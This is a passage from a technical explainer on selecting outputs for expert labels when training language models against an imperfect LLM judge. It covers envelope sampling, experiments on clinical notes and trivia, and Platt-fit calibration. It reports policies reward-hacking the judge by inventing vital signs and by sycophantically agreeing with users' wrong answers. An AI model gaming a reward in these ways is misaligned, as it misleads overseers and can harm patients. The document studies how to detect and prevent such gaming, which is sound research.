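| Note with invented findings | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

Neither model writes any note more than 1.8 times as often as the envelope draws it. Sampling equally from the two models would raise this maximum to 2, because 80% of Model B's notes contain invented findings, but only 40% of the sampled notes would.

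Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no distribution can do better than the envelope. Under the envelope, the ratio of an output's highest possible probability to its query probability is Z for every output. Any other distribution also adds up to 1, so it must give some output less probability than the envelope does, and the ratio for that output is greater than Z.

Shtarkov was working on data compression, where a message with probability p needs a code of length log(1/p). *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains this correspondence in detail. The envelope gives the code whose length exceeds that of the best code in hindsight by at most a fixed amount. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) gives that amount as log Z, and information theorists call Z the Shtarkov sum.

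The envelope minimises the coverage factor, but the bound on regret also contains the remaining judge error, which changes with the query distribution too. A query distribution with better coverage could in principle have a larger error. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore replace the error with its largest possible value. The difference between two rewards in the ball has a range of at most 2S, so its variance is at most S². The regret is then at most (β/2) × S² × the coverage factor. The envelope minimises this looser bound, but not necessarily the regret itself.

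#### The closed form

Finding the maximum over every reward in the ball sounds impossible for a language model, but it has a simple formula. Let s be the probability that the judge-optimised model writes output x. Then

$$\bar\pi(x)=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(s)}},\qquad \sigma(s)=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\ S\right\}$$

The formula comes from finding the correction that would make x as common as possible. That correction raises only x's score, because varying the other scores would use up some of the permitted disagreement without making x more common. Raising x's score by d points gives the correction a standard deviation of d√(s(1 − s)), so d can be at most the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S. The formula is the exponential tilt with x raised by that maximum. If developers instead assume that the judge is never wrong by more than M points on any output, the same formula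 holds with 2M in place of σ(s).

The formula doesn't contain the true reward, the base model's probabilities or the judge's scores. It needs only s, which developers can compute from the judge-optimised model's token probabilities. It multiplies s by a weight, which is larger for rarer outputs. With β = 2, M = 1 and S = 2, for example:

| Probability under the judge-optimised model | Weight | Probability under the envelope |
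|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 45% |
| 9% | 9.4 | 38% |
| 1% | 36 | 16% |

Samples from the judge-optimised model itself would have a worst-case coverage factor of 36 here, and the envelope reduces it to 2.2.

S is included to cap the weight at e^(βS). Without this cap, the envelope would be almost uniform over rare outputs. For a language model, these include nearly every possible string of tokens, so the experts would spend their time labelling gibberish.

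### Drawing samples from the envelope

Both sampling methods start by training the base model against the uncorrected judge, which produces the judge-optimised model. This adds a training run to the three-step protocol but uses no expert labels.

The simpler method is rejection sampling:

1. Draw an output from the judge-optimised model and compute its probability s.
2. Accept the output with probability e^(−βS) times its weight, and otherwise discard it.
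3. Repeat until there are enough accepted outputs, and send those to the experts.

The accepted outputs follow the envelope exactly, because the chance of drawing and then accepting an output is proportional to s times its weight. In the example above, rejection sampling accepts the common output 2% of the time and the rarest 65% of the time. It needs an average of e^(βS)/Z proposals per accepted sample, or about 25 in this example.

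The number of proposals rejection sampling needs per accepted sample grows exponentially with βS. The simulation with four bad outputs scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 also had one good output. With β = 2 and S = 9, rejection sampling would have needed 13 million proposals per accepted sample. In a similar simulation with four equally overrated outputs and S = 7, it would have needed 240,000. The researchers also tried 486 settings with larger output spaces, allowing 200,000 proposals in each. Only 252 settings yielded the 512 samples requested, and 167 yielded none.

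The other method trains a model to produce the envelope directly. It adds a bonus to the judge's score:

$$b(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\text{weight of }x)$$

The bonus b is between 0 and S, and is larger for outputs that the judge-optimised model rarely writes. Training the base model on the judge's score plus the bonus multiplies each of the judge-optimised model's probabilities by e^(βb), which equals the weight. Ideal training therefore produces the envelope, however large βS is.

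Dandapanthula and colleagues tested how closely real optimisers approach this ideal on the same 486 settings, each with three random seeds. Natural-gradient ascent, which accounts for how each step changes the model's probabilities, came very close every time. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, did well at low pressure. But at β = 6, when it had to estimate its steps from sampled outputs as it would in practice, it succeeded in only 81 of 486 attempts. These tests used output spaces small enough to list in full, and the researchers have not yet demonstrated the method on a language model.

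#### Choosing β, M and S

β is the optimisation pressure that the developers plan to use in training, so they don't need to choose it separately. For M, Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest the typical size of the disagreement between expert and judge on the judge-optimised model's outputs. Estimating that would itself take a few expert labels. They choose S with a small pilot batch, adjusting it until rejection sampling accepts a target share of proposals. In the clinical experiment, they used β = 10 and M = 1, and set S separately for each consultation to accept about 80%.

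At that setting, S no longer describes how wrong the judge might be. The expert's and the judge's scores both ran from 0 to 1, so the gap between them could range over at most 2 points, but the researchers allowed S to be anything from 2 to 256. Large values are necessary because a note is a long string of tokens, and any particular long string is extremely unlikely. With β = 10 and S = 2, rejection sampling accepts almost every note whose probability is well below e^(−20), about 1 in 500 million. A note of several hundred words is usually far less likely than that, so nearly every note would pass and the envelope would be the same as the judge-optimised model. M has no effect at such small probabilities, because M/√(s(1 − s)) is far larger than S.

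A high acceptance rate also limits which errors the envelope can find. Rejection sampling only discards outputs, so if it uses k proposals per accepted sample, it can make a kind of output at most k times as common. At an 80% acceptance rate, k is 1.25, so the concise notes in the earlier example could rise from 0.3% of the judge-optimised model's outputs to at most 0.4% of the labelled ones. According to the theory, the envelope should reveal errors that the judge-optimised model's outputs don't, but at this setting the labelled outputs would miss most of them too. Finding concise notes often enough would require a much lower acceptance rate or the bonus method.

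### Finding every bad output

Dandapanthula and colleagues also worked out how many labels different query distributions need in a simple case. The base model writes either one good output or, with total probability ε, one of K equally likely bad outputs. The judge overrates all the bad outputs equally. Each label corrects the judge's score for only the labeled output, so the experts must label every bad output at least once.

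Take K = 10 and ε = 0.01, and suppose first that the query distribution draws only bad outputs, all equally often. The first draw always finds a new one. After that, nine in ten draws are new, so the second takes 10/9 draws on average, the third 10/8, and the last 10. The total is

$$10\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)\approx 29$$

Sampling only bad outputs takes about 29 draws. A near-uniform query distribution also draws the good output about one time in eleven, which raises the total to 32, so about 30 labels are enough. Only one base-model sample in 100 is bad, so sampling from the base model takes 100 times as many draws as sampling only bad outputs, or about 2,900.

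Missing even one kind of bad output can do a lot of harm. If the judge scores ten kinds of bad output one point above the rest and only nine are corrected, the tenth still grows from 0.1% of outputs to 75% at β = 8.

The theorem for this case has three parts. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure rate that the developers choose. All logarithms are natural.

- **Base-model samples fail** if K is at least 8 log(1/δ) and the number of labels is at most (K/2ε) log(K / (8 log(1/δ))). At least 4 log(1/δ) bad outputs then remain unlabelled.
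- **Envelope samples succeed** with 2(K + 1) log(K/δ) labels. The experts see every bad output, and training gives the same result as training on the expert's own scores.
- **No query distribution can do much better.** With at most (K/2) log(K / (8 log(1/δ))) labels, every query distribution leaves at least 4 log(1/δ) bad outputs unlabelled.

With K = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, even 7,142 labels on outputs sampled from the base model leave at least 12 bad outputs uncorrected. At β = 8 and a one-point lead, those 12 would make up about 78% of the trained model's outputs. Sampling from the envelope needs at most 1,536 labels, and no query distribution can succeed with 71 or fewer. The envelope is "optimal" in the sense that the number of labels it needs grows at the best possible rate, K log K, but another distribution might still need far fewer labels.

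The proof for base-model samples shows that n draws miss K(1 − ε/K)^n of the K bad outputs on average, and rarely fewer than half that many. The proof of the lower limit for all query distributions uses the same count but allows every draw to be a bad output. The envelope provably gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)). The chance of missing any particular one is then at most δ/K, so the chance of missing any of the K is at most δ. The 1/(2(K + 1)) bound assumes enough optimisation pressure for the judge-optimised model to write bad outputs at least half the time, and a ball large enough for the envelope to raise the probability of each one.

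### Simulations with a few outputs

The simulations that produced the rejection costs also tested these predictions. They used 5, 9 or 17 possible outputs, four of them bad. The labels were error-free, and each corrected only the output it was given to. At β = 2, training on the uncorrected judge gave a regret of 3.3 points when all four bad outputs scored 6, and 4.0 points when they scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. Even 64 labels on outputs from the base model barely changed these regrets. With the unequal scores, 64 labels on outputs from the judge-optimised model left a regret above 3.4 points, while 64 on outputs from the envelope brought it below 0.2.

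The envelope needed more labels as the number of outputs grew. With unequal scores, it removed over 90% of the regret within 16 labels for 5 outputs, 32 for 9 and 64 for 17. Good outputs are rare under the judge-optimised model, but the envelope makes every rare output more common, including bad ones. With 17 outputs and equally overrated bad ones, 16 envelope labels were no better than 16 base-model labels. A language model has far more than 17 possible outputs, so these label counts don't apply to it. The simulations also chose M and S using the true reward, which developers don't have.

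The theorem assumes that each label repairs only one output, so it underestimates what real corrections can achieve. If a physician marks down one note for an invented blood pressure, the developers may add a rule against all invented vital signs. K is then closer to the number of kinds of fault than to the number of faulty notes, so a few labels can repair many more outputs. The theorem also doesn't account for the chance that the new rule wrongly lowers the scores of good notes.

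The theory also assumes that training produces the exact exponential tilt, with a constant β. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that under GRPO the effective weight of the KL penalty shrinks as a policy concentrates on a single output, so an envelope computed from the planned β may underestimate how far training will move the policy. A policy may also start to exploit the judge only late in training. If the preliminary run against the uncorrected judge ends before then, the judge-optimised model will rarely produce the outputs that reveal the exploit, and envelope samples that stay close to that model will probably miss them too.

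## Tests of label-selection rules

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested envelope sampling on language models twice, once with clinical notes and once with trivia questions. In both tests, labelling envelope samples prevented most of the damage that remained when the same number of base-model samples were labelled instead. However, labelling the judge-optimised model's own outputs worked about as well. Other researchers have tried labelling outputs on which a model is uncertain or two models disagree, with mixed results.

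### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The clinical experiment used 16 ACI-Bench consultations for training and 16 for evaluation. Qwen3-4B wrote the notes, and the judge, Qwen3-8B, gave them 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine elements, such as the physical examination and the vital signs. The reward was a note's total divided by 18. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physician, rating each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counting the numerical vital signs that the transcript didn't support.

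Dandapanthula and colleagues compared two sets of eight labelled notes on the same eight consultations. One set came from the base model. The other came from the envelope, by rejection sampling from a judge-optimised model trained for 64 updates. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric using the transcripts, the notes, the judge's nine scores for each note, and Terra's ratings and reasons. Its instructions allowed only changes that addressed a disagreement between Terra and the judge on those eight notes.

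The judge used each new rubric to rescore the same pool of 256 base-model notes, 16 per consultation. For each consultation, the researchers paired the best note with the worst and the second best with the second worst, then trained the base model on these 32 pairs with DPO. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds, and Terra scored 192 notes from the trained models at each stage.

| DPO updates | Quality, base-model labels | Quality, envelope labels | Three or more invented vital signs, base-model labels | Three or more invented vital signs, envelope labels |
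|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

After 128 updates, the difference in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Quality declined with base-model labels, but the original judge's average score for those notes rose from 0.830 to 0.875.

The envelope labels prevented harm, but training brought little benefit. The rise in quality from 0.651 to 0.658 and the fall in fabrication from 1.6% to 1.0% are both well within the margin of error, the latter because the rates represent only one note out of 64 and two out of 192. The difference between the two sets of labels is clearer, although 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8% came from a single seed.

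Chance in the training run also affects the results. With the first seed's rubrics, after 64 updates, 13 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs with base-model labels, and none did with envelope labels. The researchers then trained twice more with the same rubrics, changing only the optimiser's random seed. The difference was much smaller in these runs, at 15 of 128 notes with base-model labels and 10 of 128 with envelope labels.

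No physician took part. Terra supplied both the eight labels and the final scores, under instructions to count invented vital signs and never reward them. A physician who wasn't looking for this fault might overlook an invented but plausible blood pressure. The researchers did the work at Abridge, a clinical-documentation company with a commercial interest in methods like this.

Another version of the experiment used older models. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, Qwen2.5-72B judged them, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the labels and rewrote the rubric. Training against the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. With eight base-model labels, the share after training was 17.4%, and with eight envelope labels it was 0.2%. Each figure comes from 1,600 notes but only one seed. With envelope labels, 65% of the notes still contained some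 substantive fabrication, compared with 72% before training.

### How the rewritten rubrics differ

In one consultation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked "completely normal". Envelope sampling selected a note for this consultation that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and an oxygen saturation of 98%, among other figures. The judge gave the note 18 out of 18, while Terra rated it 0.5 and counted six invented values. All three rubrics based on envelope labels give the lowest vital-signs score to any note with an invented value.

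The rubrics based on base-model labels also penalise invention, but less severely. In the first seed's rubric, a false claim usually caps the affected element at 1 point. A note with no vital signs gets 0 for that element, even if nobody mentioned any during the consultation, so a note that invents them can score a point more than one that correctly leaves them out. That is enough to affect training, because the researchers treated any gap above 0.01 as a full preference, and one point out of 18 is a gap of 0.056.

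In this seed, the base-model labels led to a rule against invented vital signs, but the rule was probably too weak to rank the notes correctly. The older run fits the simpler explanation that base-model samples don't show the fault. In that run, the base-model labels led Claude to change only the scoring of the treatment plan, while the envelope labels led it to penalise fabrication in four elements, including vital signs.

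### Flattery on trivia questions

In the second experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered TriviaQA questions after the user suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. The same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user, served as the judge. The labels came from an answer key and were 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer to one question.

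Because each question had only two possible answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the result of ideal training exactly, without training a model. Their main test used 58 questions with verified answers. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and ideal training against the uncorrected judge at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%.

| Source of labelled answers | Error after 64 labels | Error after 256 labels | Draws needed to find all 116 answers |
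|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.4% | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Judge-optimised model | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

The difference comes from how often each source produces a wrong answer. The base model produces one about 3% of the time, so 256 draws include only about eight wrong answers. The envelope draws a wrong answer about half the time. With 256 draws, each question comes up about 4.4 times, so the chance of never drawing its wrong answer is 0.5^4.4, or about 5%. If 5% of the wrong answers keep their inflated scores, the error should be about 5% of 37.7%, or 1.8%, which is close to the measured 2.1%.

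Comparing 14,000 draws with 450 exaggerates the saving in expert time, because both figures include repeats and each answer needs only one label. Labelling every answer takes 116 labels whatever the source. With 58 distinct labels, the envelope still did better, with an error of 19.4% against 36.9% for the base model, but its advantage was much smaller than in the draw counts. Developers could also have listed both answers to every question and labelled the 58 wrong ones first, but they couldn't do that for clinical notes, which have far too many possible versions to list.

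The experiment tests only the choice of labels. The researchers had deliberately told the judge to reward flattery, and changing that instruction would have removed the fault.

A partial correction can also increase the judge's error. On prompts where the user denied the correct answer instead of suggesting a wrong one, the uncorrected judge had an error of 3.4%. Correcting it with base-model labels raised the error to 4.6%, while using envelope labels lowered it to 2.4%. This is probably because the base-model labels mostly changed the scores of correct answers and left the scores of competing wrong answers alone.

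### Labelling the judge-optimised model's own outputs

The simplest alternative to the envelope is to skip the reweighting and label whatever the judge-optimised model writes. In the trivia test, this did slightly worse than the envelope but far better than labelling base-model samples. With a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-9B, the two methods were nearly equal up to 64 labels. In the clinical experiment, eight notes from the judge-optimised model did at least as well as eight from the envelope. These are the results after 64 updates:

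| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.7 |
| Judge-optimised model | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.6 |

Only the difference in unsupported claims between the last two rows is too large to explain by chance. It is unsurprising that the two rows are otherwise similar, because rejection sampling accepted about 80% of the judge-optimised model's notes. Over the three seeds, the two methods chose the same note in 17 of 24 cases.

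With stronger reweighting and a 50% acceptance rate, quality was 0.630 and 11 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs. These results were still better than those with base-model labels, but there was no sign that the stronger reweighting helped.

Dandapanthula and colleagues conclude that labelling the judge-optimised model's outputs is enough when the judge overrates the bad outputs by similar amounts, as it seems to have done in both experiments. The envelope should still help when the judge overrates some faults more than others or underrates good outputs, but they have shown the advantage in the first case only in small simulations. For now, labelling the judge-optimised model's outputs is the better default, with a few base-model samples to check for good outputs that the optimised model no longer writes.

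### Selecting uncertain outputs

Active learning methods choose which examples to label, often picking those the model is least certain about. This can fail badly when a judge is confidently wrong. Suppose a judge gives a note with invented vital signs a 97% chance of being acceptable, and a note with an unclear treatment plan a 50% chance. Selecting by uncertainty sends the physician the second note, so the invented vital signs go unnoticed.

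A judge's uncertainty indicates its random errors better than its systematic ones. If the judge always rewards a full set of vital signs, it may never be uncertain about an invented set. Training also favours the outputs with the highest scores. If a score is the probability that a note is acceptable, the judge is by definition most certain about notes that score near 1. Selecting notes by uncertainty therefore steers experts away from the outputs that training will make more common.

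The same problem arises when a model's own majority vote serves as the judge. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on maths problems and rewarded answers that matched the most common answer in each group of samples. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, because training reinforced majority answers that were wrong. Supplying correct answers for a limited number of problems didn't prevent the collapse when the researchers chose those problems at random or by how the sampled answers were distributed.

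Choosing the problems where the answer key would change the training signal most worked best. The measure is the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

Here A contains the advantages under the answer key and Ã those under the majority vote. Suppose seven of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the eighth is correct. The majority vote gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the correct answer −2.65. The answer key reverses every sign, so s is about 5.7, the largest possible value for eight answers. If the majority had been right, s would be 0. A rule that selects problems with evenly split votes would skip this one.

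Calculating s requires the correct answer, so developers can't use it directly to decide what to label. Wang and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to predict s from features such as the agreement between answers, their length and the model's internal activity. Their method used the answer key for 20% of the training problems, kept the majority vote where it seemed reliable, and discarded the remaining problems. It consistently beat training on majority votes alone, but it needs labels throughout training, and far more than the eight in the clinical experiment.

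When labels train the policy directly, selecting them carefully may not be worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO on fresh outputs from models with up to 7 billion parameters, using labels from reward models and GPT-5 models. The selection rule chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent occasional collapses in the weakest model, Gemma-2B, when that model was trained for harmlessness. Ye and Benton also found that selection rules made no difference.

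### Selecting disputed labels

Another option is to ask people about cases where two models disagree. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o choose the better response in thousands of pairs and trained a reward model on those choices. For each pair, they calculated the margin

$$\Delta = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$$

where r is the reward model's score and "chosen" is the response that GPT-4o preferred. A negative margin means that the reward model prefers the other response, even though it learned from GPT-4o's choices. GPT-4o's choice in that pair therefore conflicts with the pattern of its other choices and may be a mistake.

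The method then repeats four steps:

1. Reverse GPT-4o's choice in the pairs with the most negative margins, without asking anyone.
2. Ask people to label the pairs with the next-lowest margins.
3. Retrain the reward model on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on pairs with high margins, leaving out many of the doubtful ones in between.
4. Recalculate the margins.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700 labels). On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% (about 6,500). Because it used thousands of labels, the method is not suited to a set of a few dozen.

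Xu and colleagues also trained models with DPO on the resulting labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their responses with those of the model before DPO:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, helpful and harmless responses | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

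The random and targeted versions used the same number of human labels, but they differed in more than the choice of pairs. The targeted version also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful pairs, while the random version, as described, only mixed human labels with GPT-4o's. In a test of those two steps on the first dataset, with GPT-4o mini as the initial labeller, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Without them it reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels. The comparison between the random and targeted versions therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed pairs.

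The human labels also call for some caution, because they came from existing datasets rather than new annotators. The researchers reversed every label that a reward model trained on the original labels disagreed with, which was 25% of the first dataset and 20% of the second, and treated the result as the truth. This probably corrected many human mistakes, but it also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict.

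Even with perfect human labels, this approach would be a poor way to find systematic errors. If GPT-4o always preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn the same preference. The two would then agree on the affected pairs, giving them high margins, so people would rarely see them. The method does check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those with high margins, to make sure that GPT-4o broadly shares the user's preferences. Such a small sample could reveal a serious mismatch but would probably miss a rare fault.

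### Allowing for the judge's bias

A judge's verdicts can seem informative and still be misleading. Suppose a judge favours both better answers and longer ones. If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, the judge's choices don't show how strongly it favours quality. Pairs where the better answer is shorter help to separate the two preferences. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to choose such pairs.

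In the simplest version, x is the difference in quality between two answers and w is the difference in whatever biases the judge, such as length. The probabilities that a human and the judge prefer the first answer are

$$P_{\text{human}}=\sigma(x\theta),\qquad P_{\text{judge}}=\sigma(x\theta+wa)$$

where θ is how much people value quality, a is the strength of the judge's bias, and σ again turns a number into a probability. The information about θ that remains after allowing for the bias is

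$$I = A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

Here A is the information about θ if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. If w equals x in every pair, A, C and D are equal for the judge's verdicts, so I is zero and those verdicts alone provide no information about θ. If w equals x in half the pairs and −x in the other half, C is zero when the bias is small, so no information is lost to overlap. The full method handles several features at once and gives more weight to errors that would change the trained policy more.

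The method selects which pairs the judge labels. The human labels come from a separate set, so the method doesn't directly address which pairs to send to experts. Du and colleagues tested it on archived votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbot answers, using 17 judges, 32 to 512 human votes, and 256 to 1,024 judge verdicts. They defined regret as the loss from using the fitted reward instead of one fitted to a much larger set of human votes.

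| How the judge's pairs were chosen | Regret, in thousandths | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No update to the initial reward | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most informative pairs, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Most informative pairs, allowing for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than leaving the initial reward alone. One likely reason is that the fitted reward gives the two answers in such pairs similar scores, so the judge's bias has more influence on the verdict. The rule that allowed for bias had the lowest regret, but it predicted human choices only 0.05 percentage points better than random selection, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers didn't train a language model on any of these rewards.

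The method also needs a lot of earlier data. The researchers learned which features bias each judge from 8,575 comparisons labelled by both humans and the judge, and these don't count towards the budgets above. In a simulation with little earlier data, allowing for bias did worse than ignoring it because the bias estimate was too inaccurate.

Selection can also make a well-calibrated judge miscalibrated on the selected questions. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 points on coding questions and underrates them by 10 points on medical ones. In an equal mix, its average error on long answers is zero. If a selection rule picks three coding questions for every medical one, the same judge's average error is +5 points.

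## Correcting the judge's scores with a fitted formula

The easiest way to use expert labels is to leave the judge unchanged and pass its scores through a formula. Developers choose the form of the formula, fit its parameters to match the expert's scores as closely as possible, and use the result as the reward. The simplest formulas take only the judge's score as input. They can make the scores much more accurate, but a policy trained on the corrected scores often learns exactly what it would have learned from the original ones. More complex formulas also use features of the answer being scored, such as its length, and can change which answers the policy learns to prefer.

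### Straight lines and the Platt fit

A linear correction has two parameters:

$$r = a + b\,j$$

where j is the judge's score and r the corrected one. Suppose a physician scores four drafts of one note. The line that minimises the squared error is r = 1.2j − 0.4:

| Draft | Judge | Physician | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
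| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

The correction cuts the mean squared error from 0.07 to 0.007. It removes the judge's leniency, which averaged 0.25 points, and widens the range of its scores, which was slightly too narrow. But the corrected judge still scores draft D above draft C, although the physician prefers C.

If the expert gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the corrected score should be a probability, and a straight line can produce values below 0 or above 1. The usual solution is the Platt fit, which John Platt proposed in 1999. It applies the straight line to the log-odds of the judge's probability p, then converts the result back to a probability:

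$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Developers choose a and b to make the expert's verdicts as likely as possible. The parameter b multiplies all the odds by the same factor. With a = 1 and b = −0.7, the odds halve, so a probability of 0.80 (4 to 1) becomes 0.67 (2 to 1). The parameter a corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so 0.90 (9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), while 0.50 stays the same.

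In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to ratings with more than two levels. They tested it on six judges, using 20 to 320 human labels. On average, the correction improved the judges' accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy in predicting human ratings. Accuracy can improve even if the judge's ranking of outputs stays the same, because the fit moves the cut-offs between ratings.

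If b in the linear formula and a in the Platt fit are positive, both corrections preserve the order of the scores, so they can't repair a wrong ranking.

### Which corrections change the policy

GRPO cancels any constant added to the scores and any uniform rescaling of them, so a linear correction with a positive slope leaves every advantage unchanged. None of the improvement in the table above would affect training.

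In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, and in the penalised objective itself, multiplying the scores by a slope of b has the same effect as multiplying the optimisation pressure β by b. In the earlier example, where 1% of the base model's outputs were bad, halving the scores at β = 8 would reduce the share of bad outputs after training from 97% to 36%. But it would also halve the reward for real improvements, and the developers could have done the same thing without any labels by choosing β = 4.

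A Platt fit does more under GRPO because it is curved. Suppose the judge gives three drafts probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the fit has a = 1 and b = −2:

| Judge's probability | Advantage before | Corrected probability | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.22 | 0.55 | +1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.47 |
| 0.1 | −1.22 | 0.01 | −0.92 |

The order is the same, but training now discourages the middle draft, which it previously ignored. This effect disappears when a group has only two different scores. In a group of two drafts, for example, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the gap.

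DPO uses only the order of the two answers in a pair, so an increasing map can't change which answer is marked as preferred. Developers often build the pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers, and an increasing map doesn't change which answers those are. It can change which pairs are kept if developers discard those whose scores are too close, as in the clinical experiment, because stretching the scores could push more pairs over the threshold.

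| Correction | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Multiply by a positive number | no effect | changes the strength of the reward | no effect |
| Curved increasing map, such as a Platt fit | can change the relative gaps | changes the gaps | no effect |
| Term for length or another feature | can change the order | can change the order | can change the order |

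A correction that adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt also cancels out in training. Suppose a judge scores cardiology notes ten points too high and dermatology notes five points too high. Subtracting those amounts gives a more accurate report of the model's quality, but it doesn't change what the policy learns, because training compares drafts from the same consultation. A correction changes the policy only if it reorders answers to the same prompt or, when the algorithm uses the gaps between their scores, changes those gaps.

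### A Platt-corrected judge in training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths problems against a judge whose scores they corrected with a Platt fit. Their company, FuturixAI, had built the judge on Qwen3.8-27B. Given a problem and an answer, the judge returns the probability that the final answer is correct. It generates no text and is not given the reference answer. The researchers ran the judge twice on each answer, switching the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and averaged the two probabilities before applying the fit.

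The paper's abstract describes calibration with about a hundred labels, but that number comes from tests on fixed data. For the training runs, the researchers fitted the two parameters on 1,024 answers, which they marked right or wrong using an answer key. Four models other than the policy wrote these answers. The researchers then kept the fit fixed for 100 steps of GRPO, sampling eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. This version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the curve of the Platt fit could affect training.

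The researchers compared this reward with three others. One came from Qwen3.8-27B itself, using the probabilities it gave to the two option letters. This ordinary judge had the same prompt and its own Platt fit on the same labels. The other two rewards were the answer key and a coin flip. They tested the trained models on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems:

| Reward used in training | MATH500 accuracy |
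|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2% |
| Coin flip | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge with Platt fit | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge with Platt fit | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

FuturixAI's judge raised accuracy on the benchmark's hardest problems from 44.8% to 51.7%. The coin-flip result shows the gain came from the reward, not just from the training procedure. The 95% interval for the judge's difference from the answer key runs from −1.75 to +1.5 points, so the two were about equally good here.

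The experiment provides little evidence about the value of the correction, because no run used an uncorrected judge. The fitted correction was also mild, with parameters a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turn scores of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 into 0.92, 0.36 and 0.03. It keeps answers in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. In this example, the gap between the top two scores widens from 0.45 to 0.56, and the gap between the bottom two narrows from 0.45 to 0.34.

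During training, FuturixAI's judge was better calibrated on the policy's own answers than the ordinary judge, with an expected calibration error of 0.074 versus 0.141 over 25,600 samples. It was also slightly better at scoring right answers above wrong ones, which must come from the judge itself, since a Platt fit can't change the ranking. Even so, the 1.3-point difference between the two trained policies is within the margin of error (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge's scores provided a useful training signal in those groups.

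Training showed no sign of reward hacking. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But training lasted only 100 steps, and some of the exploits described earlier took hold only after 700 or more. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used only one random seed per reward and trained a single small policy on mathematics alone.

#### Hard problems

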